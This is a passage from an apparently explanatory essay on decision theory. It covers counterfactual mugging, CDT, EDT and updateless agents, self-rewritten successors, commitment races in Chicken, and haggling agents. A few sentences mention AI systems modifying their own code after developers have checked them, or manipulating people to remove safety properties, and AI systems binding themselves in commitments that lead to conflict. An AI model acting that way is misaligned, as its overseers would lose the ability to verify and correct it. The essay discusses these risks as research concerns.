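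Omega might also make its forecasts without simulating anyone. Neal argues that the method of prediction matters in Newcomb's problem. He thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, such a simulation would be conscious and could not tell whether it was the real person, so causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. A less accurate predictor could rely on statistical patterns instead, using facts such as a person's age and the courses she has taken. Neal thinks it is then rational to take both boxes, even if the predictor is accurate enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one.

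The same distinction separates the two reasons for paying Omega. Suppose Omega forecasts from a questionnaire and is right 60% of the time. The policy of paying then has an expected value $50 higher than the policy of refusing (−50 + 500 × 0.2 = 50), so an updateless agent pays. But Omega makes this forecast without simulating anyone, so a causal decision theorist who knows how the questionnaire works has no obvious reason to think she might be a simulation.

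### Can a causal decision theorist always reach the best policy this way?

Some philosophers would say that she should still regard the forecast as an instance of herself. If behaviour is what makes something an instance of you, a forecast that matches your choice might count as one even if nobody has simulated your thoughts in detail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the limits of this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, where "anthropics" means the theory of what to believe about who and where you are.

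They consider an agent who chooses how likely she is to take each available act, in an environment where other things, such as forecasts, depend on those probabilities. They then look for beliefs about her own location under which causal decision theory would rank no single act above those prescribed by the policy that is best *ex ante*, provided she expects to follow that policy. The beliefs they use extend a rule known as thirding, under which the probability she assigns to being in a given situation is proportional to the expected number of copies of her in it.

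Their main result is that suitable beliefs exist whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning it varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. A causal decision theorist with those beliefs can then approve any policy that is best *ex ante*.

Counterfactual mugging with an imperfect predictor meets this condition. You can model a predictor of accuracy q as one that simulates you with probability 2q − 1 and otherwise guesses by tossing another coin. You win half the time, so a simulated you faces Omega's request with probability (2q − 1)/2, while the real you faces it with probability 1/2. Weighting the $1,000 gain and the $100 loss by these probabilities gives 500(2q − 1) − 50, the same expression as before. So a causal decision theorist who identifies with the forecast in this way pays when q is above 0.55 and refuses when it is below, as an updateless agent does.

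The result is weaker than it may look, because causal decision theory can permit bad policies as well as the best one. Suppose that when you win, Omega runs two simulations and awards the prize only if both pay. The policy of paying is still worth $450. But if you expect to refuse, you expect the other simulation to refuse too. Paying would then achieve nothing if you were simulated and would cost you $100 if you were real, so you refuse, as you expected to. Cooper and colleagues give a starker example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma played between twins. Causal decision theory permits cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, the best policy, but also with a probability of about 0.36, the worst one available.

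They also prove that the approach can fail altogether if the dependence is discontinuous, for example if a forecast changes abruptly at some probability. In at least one such problem, causal decision theory does not permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs the agent could have about her location. They call beliefs reasonable, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of herself that might exist and gives no credence to situations that could not arise.

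The agent and her copies must also be able to randomize independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor who has simulated you has put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you should pick a box at random, which earns you 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, you will always pick the empty box, and the best policy is to take neither. But a causal decision theorist who thinks she may be the real player will still prefer to take whichever box she thinks the simulation was less likely to choose.

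Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They even allow an agent to think that she might be something whose observations differ from her own, because otherwise differently coloured shoes would be enough for her to rule out being her twin. This makes the method more general, but an agent who refuses to pay can object that her evidence should settle what she believes about who she is, and that she should not adjust those beliefs to justify a particular policy. If she knows that Omega's forecast came from a questionnaire, she may conclude that she is the person who filled it in and keep her $100.

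## How the moment of adoption fixes what can still be gained

An agent who expects to meet Omega can decide how to respond before the coin is tossed, and if she can rewrite her own decision procedure, she can turn herself into an agent that will pay. The literature uses "Son of X" for the agent that an agent X would turn itself into if it could; a plainer term is *successor*. X chooses its successor as it chooses anything else, using its present theory and beliefs, so what the successor can gain from predictors depends on what X believed, and could still affect, when it made the rewrite.

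### What a causal decision theorist turns herself into

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claimed that causal and evidential decision-makers would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems, if they had the option. Timeless decision theory treats the decision-maker as a computation that can be correlated with other computations, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* goes further, claiming that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use causal decision theory (CDT) would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. That may well be right, but abandoning CDT does not by itself make an agent updateless.

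Suppose a CDT agent learns on Tuesday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. If the predictor will examine her on Wednesday, writing a successor that takes one box will cause it to fill the opaque box, which gains her almost $1 million. If the predictor examined her on Monday, nothing she does can change what is in the box, and a one-boxing successor would only forgo $1,000. So she writes a successor that takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the second.

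Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same split. The successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor itself, and both boxes if Omega examined the parent and inferred what the successor would be. The moment of the rewrite has "magical significance" for the successor and for any agents it creates, which will also care whether Omega's knowledge of them is an effect of that first rewrite.

Whether the successor can still gain from a prediction depends on whether the rewrite causally affected that prediction, and the prediction's date is only a rough guide to this. For example, two predictors might both make their forecasts on Wednesday and reach the same answer, one by scanning the successor and the other by running a snapshot of the parent taken on Monday, before the rewrite. The successor takes one box with the first predictor and both boxes with the second, because the rewrite had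 no effect on the snapshot.

The agent wants as much money as possible, but she compares successors by CDT, which holds Monday's forecast fixed. On that comparison, a successor that always takes one box does $1,000 worse whenever the predictor examined her on Monday. That successor would in fact end up richer if Monday's predictor had foreseen it. But if the agent reasoned that the predictor must have foreseen what she is about to write, she would no longer be using CDT, and she could take one box without any rewrite.

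A deeper complaint is that the rewrite protects the agent's values only against later observations. The successor still ignores every counterfactual possibility that does not lie in the future of the rewrite, however much an earlier version of the agent would have cared about it. This can hurt the successor outside Newcomb's problem too. If a blackmailer chose the agent as a victim based on a Monday scan, the successor will give in whenever that is less bad than having the threat carried out, since refusing cannot undo that choice.

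Successors matter to AI safety because a system may change itself after a developer has checked it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that designing a highly capable system with the right properties is not enough if the system will be motivated to remove them, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. He therefore studies which properties of an agent persist over time, a kind of persistence he calls tiling, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Causal decision theory does not persist in an agent that expects to meet predictors and can easily rewrite itself.

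### Twenty muggings and one rewrite

Suppose twenty predictors each play counterfactual mugging with the agent once, asking for $100 if she loses the toss and offering $1,000 if she wins. Before the toss, being an agent who pays is worth $450 per mugging on average. Ten predictors scan her on Monday and the other ten on Wednesday. She has one chance to rewrite herself, on Tuesday. The predictors toss all twenty coins early on Monday and leave them under numbered cups until Friday, when they lift the cups, ask for money and hand out prizes. The agent may see some of the coins before Tuesday.

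The sums depend on what the predictors foresee. Assume that each predictor forecasts without error what the agent would do on Friday if that predictor's coin had gone against her. The forecast accounts for everything that would have happened to her in that case, including what she would have seen under the cups and how she would have rewritten herself. A Monday predictor therefore already knows what she will write on Tuesday. Assume also that the rewrite is free and binding, and that the agent knows all of this.

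An agent who has been updateless from the start pays whenever she loses and expects to gain 20 × $450 = $9,000. A CDT or EDT agent who never rewrites herself refuses every request on Friday and gets nothing.

On Tuesday, the CDT agent can still affect the ten Wednesday forecasts, so she writes a successor that pays those predictors, which is worth $4,500. She cannot affect the Monday forecasts, so paying the Monday predictors would cost $100 in about half of the ten cases, or $500 on average, and would bring about no prizes. The successor therefore refuses to pay them. The Monday predictors predicted this and award nothing, so she forfeits $4,500.

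The EDT agent treats her rewrite as evidence about Monday's forecasts as well. If she has not looked under any cup, writing a successor that pays everyone suggests that the Monday predictors predicted payment, so she writes it and expects the full $9,000.

Every coin she sees before Tuesday reduces her expected total by $450. Suppose she looks under the seventh cup and finds that she has lost. She knows there will be no prize, and a successor that pays the seventh predictor would cost her $100 for no gain, so she writes one that refuses. If she finds instead that she has won, she might like to write a successor that would have paid, since this costs her nothing. But the predictor forecasts what she would have done after seeing a loss, and she would then have written a successor that refuses. Writing one that pays after a win is poor evidence of what she would do with $100 at stake. The seventh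 predictor therefore withholds the prize, and looking has cost her $450 on average. If she sees k coins, her expected total, judged from before she looked, is 9,000 − 450k dollars.

| | Ten Monday muggings | Ten Wednesday muggings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless from the start | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| CDT agent's successor, no coin seen | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| EDT agent's successor, no coin seen | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
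| EDT agent's successor, four Monday and two Wednesday coins seen | $2,700 | $3,600 | $6,300 |
| CDT or EDT agent who never rewrites herself | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The CDT agent also loses $450 for each Wednesday coin she sees too early. Looking at a Monday coin costs her nothing, because she has already forfeited the gain from that mugging.

The $9,000 in the EDT agent's row is the most she can expect. If the Monday predictors could see only what she was like on Monday and not what she would become, they would predict that she would refuse to pay, and they would award no prizes. Knowing this, she would write the same successor as the CDT agent and expect $4,500. The agent who was updateless from the start would still expect $9,000, because she already meant to pay when the predictors scanned her on Monday.

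### How knowledge ends evidential influence

An EDT agent can gain from forecasts she cannot cause because her choice is evidence about them, but only while she remains uncertain. A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy shows this without a predictor or coin. You and the copy sit in separate rooms, and each of you can pay $1 to send the other $3. If you both pay, you each gain $2. But whatever the copy does, you save $1 by not paying, so a causal decision theorist keeps the dollar. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains that under EDT, your similarity to the copy is evidence that you will choose alike, which can make paying worthwhile.

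How much it is worth depends on a difference between two probabilities, which serves in Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, as the measure of an agent's influence over another. For your influence over the copy, it is

d = P(copy pays | you pay) − P(copy pays | you don't pay).

Paying changes an EDT agent's expected result by 3d − 1 dollars, so she pays if d is above one third. At d = 0.5, paying gains her 50 cents on average, and at d = 0.1 it would lose her 70 cents.

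Now suppose an EDT agent who was about to pay reads a note revealing the copy's move. Both probabilities become 1 if the copy paid and 0 if it didn't. Either way d is zero, so she keeps her dollar.

The outcome is worse if the copy knows that you will receive the note. It can then predict that you will keep your dollar whatever the note reveals. Since its paying would be no evidence that you will pay, it keeps its dollar too, and neither of you gains anything. If the copy is close enough to you that you would otherwise both have paid, avoiding the note would be worth almost $2 to you. An updateless agent can read the note without this loss. Her policy is to pay if the copy paid and keep her dollar if it didn't. The copy foresees this and pays, so each of them gains $2.

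A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* claims that updatelessness prevents information from harming you, because you react to news as your past self would have wanted. The commenter allows an exception for a perverse agent that punishes others merely for having learned something. But this protection covers only someone who was already updateless when the news arrived, or who will act as though she had been.

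Most evidence does far less damage than the note. Suppose a cheap test reveals whether the copy's program resembles yours. You think positive and negative results are equally likely, and d would be 0.5 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. Your present d is the average, 0.3, so paying without the test loses 10 cents on average. If you and the copy both take the test and pay only after a positive result, you gain 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average, less the price of the test. An EDT agent will therefore buy the test if it costs less than 25 cents.

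The test changes your estimate of your influence without lowering it on average, whereas the note is certain to lower it to zero. Finnveden proves that evidence leaves your estimated influence the same on average, as long as the evidence is neither the other agent's choice nor an effect of that choice. The proof assumes "no prediction", which means roughly that agents observe nothing correlated with one another's choices except through their own choices and the effects of those choices.

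Even learning what someone has chosen need not end cooperation. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has paid. (One of them has to go first and gets a random report.) Alice now has little influence over her right-hand neighbour, but her $10 would come from her left-hand neighbour, whose choice she has not seen. She may still pay, because paying is a sign that her left-hand neighbour will pay her.

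Being well informed therefore does not harm an EDT agent in these games. She loses when she learns the particular choice or outcome that her own choice would otherwise have been evidence about. Finnveden adds a case in which the harmful fact is about the agent's own position. Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power later, and both would favour an arrangement under which whoever gains it helps the other. Once Alice learns that she alone has power, she has no more reason to help Bob than to pay the mugger in counterfactual mugging after seeing that she lost the coin flip.

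### Whose correlations the successor uses

Finnveden argues that an EDT agent who rewrites herself before she has seen anything does not simply become an updateless EDT agent, as the table might suggest. In the example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can choose a program that never pays or one that runs updateless EDT, and two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the updateless program. She also thinks that her own choice is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any program will do.

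If Alice chose the updateless program, it would pay. It would calculate that paying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and that not paying is worth almost nothing, because its counterpart would not pay either. But Alice expects the same amount from Bob's side whichever program she chooses, so she chooses the program that never pays, because she expects one that pays to leave her a dollar worse off.

An EDT agent thus wants her successor to help those whose choices were correlated with *hers* when she made it, but not to help others merely because their choices turn out to be correlated with the successor's. Finnveden conjectures that this holds in general. The conclusion depends on Alice and Bob being unable to see each other's programs. If they could, the updateless program would be a much better choice for Alice, since Bob's side could respond to it.

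The argument leaves out prediction, so it doesn't directly cover the twenty muggings. But the EDT agent's successor pays the Monday predictors for a similar reason, since the agent's choice on Tuesday was evidence about their forecasts. Her beliefs on Tuesday determine whether the successor pays, and the successor can't revise that decision later. If she had believed that the forecasts had nothing to do with what she wrote, she would have written a successor that refused, even if its actions on Friday were going to match the forecasts perfectly.

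### Whether a late change can recover the money

Suppose the agent lets her chance to become updateless on Tuesday go by and gets another on Thursday, after she has looked under all twenty cups. She can still earn prizes by becoming updateless then, because the predictors award them according to what she would do on Friday, regardless of when she became updateless.

If on Thursday she goes back to the probabilities she held before the coins were tossed, and the predictors foresaw that she would, she does as well as someone who had always been updateless. On average, she pays $1,000 for ten losing coins and receives $10,000 for ten winning ones, a net gain of $9,000. She may therefore lose nothing by adopting the policy late, even though half of the forecasts were made three days earlier and she can already see how every coin landed.

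For this to work, the forecasts have to reflect her change of mind. As in a single mugging at these stakes, the change is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of getting the prize after a win by more than ten percentage points. If the predictors ignore the change, she loses $50 per mugging on average. A predictor, like the hitchhiker's driver, might foresee that she will think the problem over and be convinced. If she changes her mind only because she happens to sit next to a persuasive philosopher on a train, the predictors would have to foresee that meeting too.

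The change must also extend to the cases in which she loses. An agent who sees the merits of paying only after learning that she has won gets no prize, because the predictors ask what she would have done if she had lost. And she must make the change before she acts. If one of the predictors asked for its $100 on Wednesday and she refused, it would have foreseen the refusal, and changing on Thursday could not alter that.

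When a predictor forecasts conduct, then, the deadline is the moment of acting, whereas for Kavka's toxin it was midnight. How much she can expect also depends on which earlier beliefs she returns to. If she had looked under six cups by Tuesday and returned on Thursday only to her Tuesday beliefs, she would still refuse to pay for any losing coins among those six, and would expect $6,300.

So a late change can recover everything, but it is hard to see why an updateful agent would make it. By Thursday, she has typically seen about ten losing coins, and neither CDT nor EDT recommends paying for a coin already known to be lost. Changing would cost her about $1,000 and, by either theory, gain her nothing, so an agent who strictly follows one of them won't change. The predictors foresee this, so they don't award her the prizes they would have given someone who changed on Thursday.

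This argument assumes that the agent can easily make exceptions. Suppose an EDT agent has seen ten of the coins, five of them losing, and the other ten are still under their cups. She would like a successor that pays only for the unseen coins, which is worth $4,500. But suppose her only choice is whether to adopt a general rule of paying every predictor. Adopting it costs her $500 for the five losses she knows about and still leaves her $4,000 better off, so she adopts it. She would adopt it even if all ten visible coins had gone against her, because that would cost only $1,000. The predictors foresee this and award prizes on the coins she has seen as well. Judged from before the toss, the agent who cannot make exceptions expects $9,000, twice as much as the agent who can. A person who relies on habit or character may be unable to make exceptions, but an AI system that can edit its own code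 line by line probably can.

An agent might also have a reason to pay that does not depend on coins whose results she hasn't seen. If she thinks she may be a simulation inside one of the forecasts, then even by CDT's standards, paying could cause a prize to be awarded. Or she may care for its own sake about what happens to her in worlds where the coin fell the other way, a concern that an updateful agent drops once evidence rules those worlds out. Paying would then serve her values even though she knows which world she is in. Few people seem to have this concern, and an agent who has lost it has no reason, by her present values, to want it back.

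She could also change because she becomes convinced that updateless decision theory is correct. People change their minds about theories without asking whether the old theory recommends it, so the lack of a motive under CDT or EDT doesn't show that nobody will change late. But the argument that convinces her can't rest on what she expects to gain on Friday, given what she has seen. Even a developer who could rewrite her on Thursday would leave her as she was, if the developer had seen the same coins and cared only about how much money she ended up with.

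## Early and late commitment in bargaining

The predictors in the twenty muggings followed fixed rules and had nothing to gain or lose from the agent's decision. In a negotiation, the other party has its own interests and can also make commitments, and it may try to do so before the agent does.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other on a narrow road. Each can either swerve or dare the other by driving on.

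| | He swerves | He dares |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | Each gets something between −1 and 0 | She gets −1, he gets 0 |
| She dares | She gets 0, he gets −1 | They crash and get −10 each |

Each driver does best to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. The game therefore has two equilibria (pairs of choices that neither driver can improve on by changing only their own choice) in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

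She can commit to driving straight by pulling off her steering wheel and throwing it out of the window where he can see it. He then has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. If he responds to what he sees by taking the better option, he swerves and she gets 0.

Throwing out her steering wheel works only if the other driver learns of it in time to swerve. If he is wearing a blindfold or has already thrown out his own wheel, she has only lost the ability to swerve. The blindfold is also a kind of commitment, since a driver who wears one has to act on whatever he believed when he put it on.

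### The race to commit

In a *commitment race*, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such races can end in disaster. He focuses on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, because by then giving in has better consequences. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.

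A commitment race depends on the order in which the parties learn about each other, which can differ from the chronological order of events. According to Kokotajlo, an agent of this kind submits at each point in its deliberation to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. It can learn of one just by thinking. In a game of Chicken, if one driver reflects on the other's character and incentives, she may conclude that he has surely committed to driving straight, and then swerving will look best to her. If he can predict that she will reason this way, he can safely commit. She would have done better to throw out her steering wheel before thinking about him, and the same is true of him.

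Suppose she believes that if she stops to think, he will commit in the meantime and she will have to concede, which gives her −1 for certain. Let p be the chance that he has already committed without knowing what she will do. If she commits now, she crashes with probability p, and otherwise he sees her commitment and swerves. Her expected payoff from committing is therefore −10p, which is better than −1 if p is below 1/10.

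At p = 1/20, she expects −0.5 from committing, so she commits. If he also puts the chance that she'll commit at 1/20, he commits too, and they crash. Each made the better choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs were badly wrong because the other driver reasoned the same way. More thought about the other driver might have revealed the mistake, but each hurried to commit before thinking.

The pressure to commit is weaker if she would lose less by waiting. If she thinks they have a fair chance of reaching an agreement, so that she would lose only 0.4 on average by waiting, she will commit only if p is below 4%. If p is 5%, she will wait.

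Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents that expect to bargain have a reason to do it early. When Kokotajlo first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He writes that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

Even commitments meant only for self-defence can lead to conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

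A division of land shows how the standards can conflict. Suppose two parties have 100 acres to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values every acre at 1. The second values an acre at 2 but has no use for more than 50. Under the Nash solution, each gets 50 acres. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first gets about 67 acres and the second about 33, so that each has two thirds of its best possible result. If each party commits to the standard that favours it, they will demand about 117 acres in total.

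Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes AI systems to make such commitments early, before they are clever enough to avoid them. He also thinks AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by altering their own code, and could more easily convince others that they had done so. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

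### What a late adopter can still get

Suppose a driver has always given way when that was the better option, and she becomes updateless only when a rival is already on the road.

If he has not committed and is watching her, she has lost nothing by becoming updateless late. She throws out her wheel, he swerves, and she gets 0. But she didn't need to become updateless to do this, since a causal decision theorist would also throw out her wheel because doing so causes him to swerve.

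If he has already committed, and would have done so whatever he expected her to do, she should swerve. An agent who had always been updateless would also swerve, because no policy of hers could have prevented his commitment.

The difficult case is a rival who committed because he expected her to swerve. Suppose that, under her earlier prior, one rival in twenty is stubborn and commits whatever her policy is. The other nineteen are calculating and commit only if they predict that she will swerve. She cannot tell the two kinds apart. If her policy is to swerve whenever she sees a commitment, all twenty will commit and she will get −1 each time. If her policy has always been to dare even when she sees a commitment, the calculating rivals will swerve and she will crash only into the stubborn one, for an average of −0.5. Daring is the better of these two policies as long as fewer than one rival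 in ten is stubborn.

A late adopter who returns to this prior and dares can recover that bargaining power if the calculating rivals foresee her change of mind. They will then never commit, and her expected payoff is −0.5, the same as for someone who has always dared. But if they predict her behavior from her past conduct, they will all have committed. She will crash into them all and get −10, instead of the −1 she would have got by keeping her old habits.

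Let f be the chance that a calculating rival's forecast reflects her change. She then deters a rival drawn from all twenty with probability 0.95f, so daring is worth −10(1 − 0.95f), which is better than −1 only if f is above about 95%. This threshold is far higher than in counterfactual mugging, where ten percentage points were enough, because a late adopter in Chicken risks an extra loss of 9 to avoid a loss of 1.

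Thinking that she might be a simulation in her rival's forecast also helps her less. If she is, daring will leave the real driver better off by 1, but if she is the real driver, it will leave her worse off by 9. On this reasoning, daring makes sense only if she is more than 90% confident that she is simulated.

A stubborn rival may himself be an updateless agent who settled his policy earlier. If many drivers reason as she does, stubborn drivers are no longer rare, and the prior that made daring attractive is out of date. Two late adopters who both choose their policies using their earlier belief that stubborn drivers are rare may crash the first time they meet.

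### Whether updateless agents have to race

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an updateless agent would hurry to commit before learning too much. He argues that the agent can study its rival for as long as it likes, because what it learns will not make it give way unless its policy already called for it. He thinks commitment races arise only between agents who respond foolishly when someone shows them a commitment.

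He illustrates a better response with the Ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 if they can agree on a division and otherwise get nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6. You agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand before you had thought about it doesn't help him. Your refusals also lose you money, because you get about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 you would get by always agreeing.

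A similar proposal for Chicken is to refuse to respond to a bare commitment in the way that suits whoever made it. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each −0.5 on average. If one driver commits to daring instead, the other can dare with probability q. The committed driver then gets −10q on average, which is worse than the coin toss if q is above 1/20. So the other driver dares slightly more than one time in twenty and otherwise swerves, which gives her about −1.45 on average.

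| What she does when she sees a commitment | Her result if he has committed | Her result if she deters him | Chance of deterring him needed to beat always swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | −1 | Does not deter him | – |
| Always dares | −10 | 0 | 90% |
| Dares just over 1 time in 20 | −1.45 | −0.5, by coin toss | 47% |

A late adopter does much better by refusing occasionally than by always daring. If one rival in twenty is stubborn, she comes out ahead when a calculating rival has at least an even chance of foreseeing her change, whereas always daring requires a 95% chance. If he fails to foresee it, her average loss is 1.45 rather than 10. But the calculation assumes that he can forecast how often she will dare and will accept a coin toss as a fair alternative.

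Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logical facts, agrees that an updateless agent need not avoid information. He thinks the difficulty is deciding whether her actions should depend on it. If they depend on what her rival does, she can avoid a crash but he may be able to exploit her, whereas ignoring what he does makes her harder to exploit but more likely to crash. Soto argues that no rule can settle this for every prior. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, even though each policy is best according to the prior of the agent who chose it.

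Appeals to fairness face the same difficulty. In the Ultimatum game, a player who thinks his fair share is $6 can copy Yudkowsky's method. When you ask for $5, he agrees with a probability slightly below 4/5, so on average you get less than the $4 he considers fair for you. He might even punish you for having a different standard of fairness. Yudkowsky answers that you should refuse to reward such escalation and let him lose out. Soto replies that you lose money too, and that he has seen no convincing reason to expect most highly capable agents to share one standard.

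*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a related weakness. An agent that chooses its policy without looking at its evidence is less able to tell which equilibrium it is in. In Chicken, a driver who responds to what she sees can notice that her rival is not swerving, and swerve herself. An updateless driver swerves in that situation only if her prior gave enough weight to rivals she could not deter.

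Yudkowsky grants that there is a structural problem here that he doesn't know how to solve, and he offers his examples to illustrate what a solution would have to achieve. His point about information holds for an agent whose policy others could anticipate. Soto's objection is more serious for a late adopter, because her rivals may have settled their policies when they had good reason to expect her to give way.

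### A lone causal agent among updateless ones

An agent can also lose by becoming updateless when nobody has made a threat or a commitment. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists one such case, a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, as an unsolved problem.

Omega has built two AI systems that use timeless decision theory, the forerunner of updateless decision theory. You design a third system, and Omega's two read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once, without telling either which system it is facing. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

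Suppose you submit a system that uses causal decision theory. Each of Omega's systems knows that it is equally likely to face the other one, which will choose as it does, or yours, which will defect. Its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Your system defects against whichever one it meets and gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless system, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. A causal decision theorist who could become updateless before the game, with the other players watching, would therefore do better to keep using causal decision theory.

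Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a version with one causal agent and 99 agents that use logical decision theory, his name for a family that includes the timeless and updateless theories. The 99 must all cooperate, because otherwise they would defect against one another, so the causal agent can defect against them all. With Dai's payoffs, each of the 99 would average about 4.95 and the causal agent 6.

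The causal player has this advantage only if the other two players are timeless. If two of the three are causal, the remaining timeless player can never meet another timeless player, so it defects too and everyone gets 1. A commenter on Dai's post thinks the case illustrates a more general point, that a player benefits when others believe their choices are correlated with its own and it knows they are not.

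When Dai first described the case, Yudkowsky suggested that the timeless systems might defect against any causal system to give its designer a reason to submit a timeless one. But this would work only if the designer responded to incentives. If the causal system arose by random mutation, the threat would influence nobody, and carrying it out would lower each timeless system's payoff by 1.5 on average.

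### Lowering demands step by step

Vanessa Kosoy responded to Dai's list with an account of agents that reach agreements by gradually asking for less. The account is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of the world. Such an agent starts with its most optimistic hypothesis, the one under which it could guarantee itself the most, and moves to less optimistic ones until it finds one that works.

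When several of these agents play a game repeatedly, they go through a process Kosoy calls haggling. Each agent starts by holding out for its best possible result, then slowly lowers its demand. Once a group can secure what all its members are asking for, it locks in that arrangement. The remaining agents keep lowering their demands until another group can do the same.

Suppose a man and a woman bargain over how to play repeated rounds of Chicken, and taking turns to swerve is better for both than both swerving every time. Each starts by demanding an average payoff of 0, which they cannot both have. If they lower their demands at the same pace, the demands become compatible at −0.5 each, and they take turns. If he lowers his demand half as fast as she does, the demands become compatible at −2/3 for her and −1/3 for him, so she dares in one round out of three. If he keeps demanding 0 until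 she is down to −1, he can dare every time.

Haggling therefore doesn't remove the advantage of being stubborn. Kosoy compares being slow to lower one's demands to daring in Chicken. But each haggler eventually gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, which for a driver in Chicken is −1. A late adopter who took up haggling could get a worse deal than a rival, but in the long run she would not keep crashing into him.

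Kosoy first claimed that hagglers always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, but she later withdrew the claim. Two hagglers who lower their demands at very different rates can end up defecting against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. With more than two players, the outcome can be inefficient even if the game is symmetric and the agents are identical.

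In Dai's three-player game, identical hagglers always cooperate. If the hagglers differ, one may defect while the other two cooperate, or all three may defect. Kosoy thinks a causal agent could adopt at least one form of haggling in this game without doing worse than before, which would remove the reason not to change. But she wasn't sure what would happen if a haggler played Chicken against a causal agent.

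She doesn't consider the variety of outcomes a defect. In Chicken, a boulder in effect gets the best result, because any sensible agent swerves for it. If an ideal decision theory led to a single outcome in every game, two agents using it would get the same result as each other in Chicken, and both would do worse than the boulder. She concludes that no prior is best against all opponents.

Dai found Kosoy's treatment of the three-player game plausible, provided that the mathematics worked out. But he said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of a haggler's prior were arbitrary, and Kosoy accepts that the choice is partly subjective. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a fuller account, sketches an informal argument that repeated games between two hagglers typically, though not always, lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes.

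### Making failed bargaining less costly

The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that if both sides race, the proposal could keep a slight overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster.

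*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a formal result on limiting the damage when demands conflict. It describes strategies for agents that can read each other's programs. If both agents adopt them, neither ends up worse off than under the possible agreement it likes least. In Chicken, the agreement a driver likes least is the one in which she swerves and the other dares, so a similar guarantee would mean that neither driver could do worse than −1, even if both had committed to daring. A late adopter can benefit from such a guarantee only if her rival has also adopted a suitable strategy and the two can verify each other's programs before either acts on its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

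## Which prior a late adopter should act on

An agent who becomes updateless late has to choose her policy by some earlier set of probabilities, and there are usually several she could use. In counterfactual mugging, this choice can decide whether she pays. Let p be the probability she gives to losing the toss. If Omega never errs, asks for $100 and offers a prize of $1,000, the policy of paying is worth

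1,000(1 − p) − 100p = 1,000 − 1,100p

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better if p is below 10/11, or about 91%.

Suppose Omega tells her that she has lost, and she is 99% sure that she heard correctly. If she becomes updateless at that moment and takes 0.99 as her prior, paying is worth −$89 and she refuses. If she goes back to the 0.5 she would have given before the toss, paying is worth $450 and she pays. Either way, she follows the policy that is best under the prior she uses.

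| Prior probability of losing | Value of paying, $1,000 prize | Value of paying, $10,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $450 | $4,950 |
| 0.9 | $10 | $910 |
| 0.95 | −$45 | $405 |
| 0.99 | −$89 | $1 |
| 0.999 | −$98.90 | −$89.90 |

The value she forfeits can't determine which prior she should use, because that value itself depends on a prior. With a prior of 0.95, for example, refusing the $1,000 version forfeits nothing.

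### The agent's beliefs when she changes

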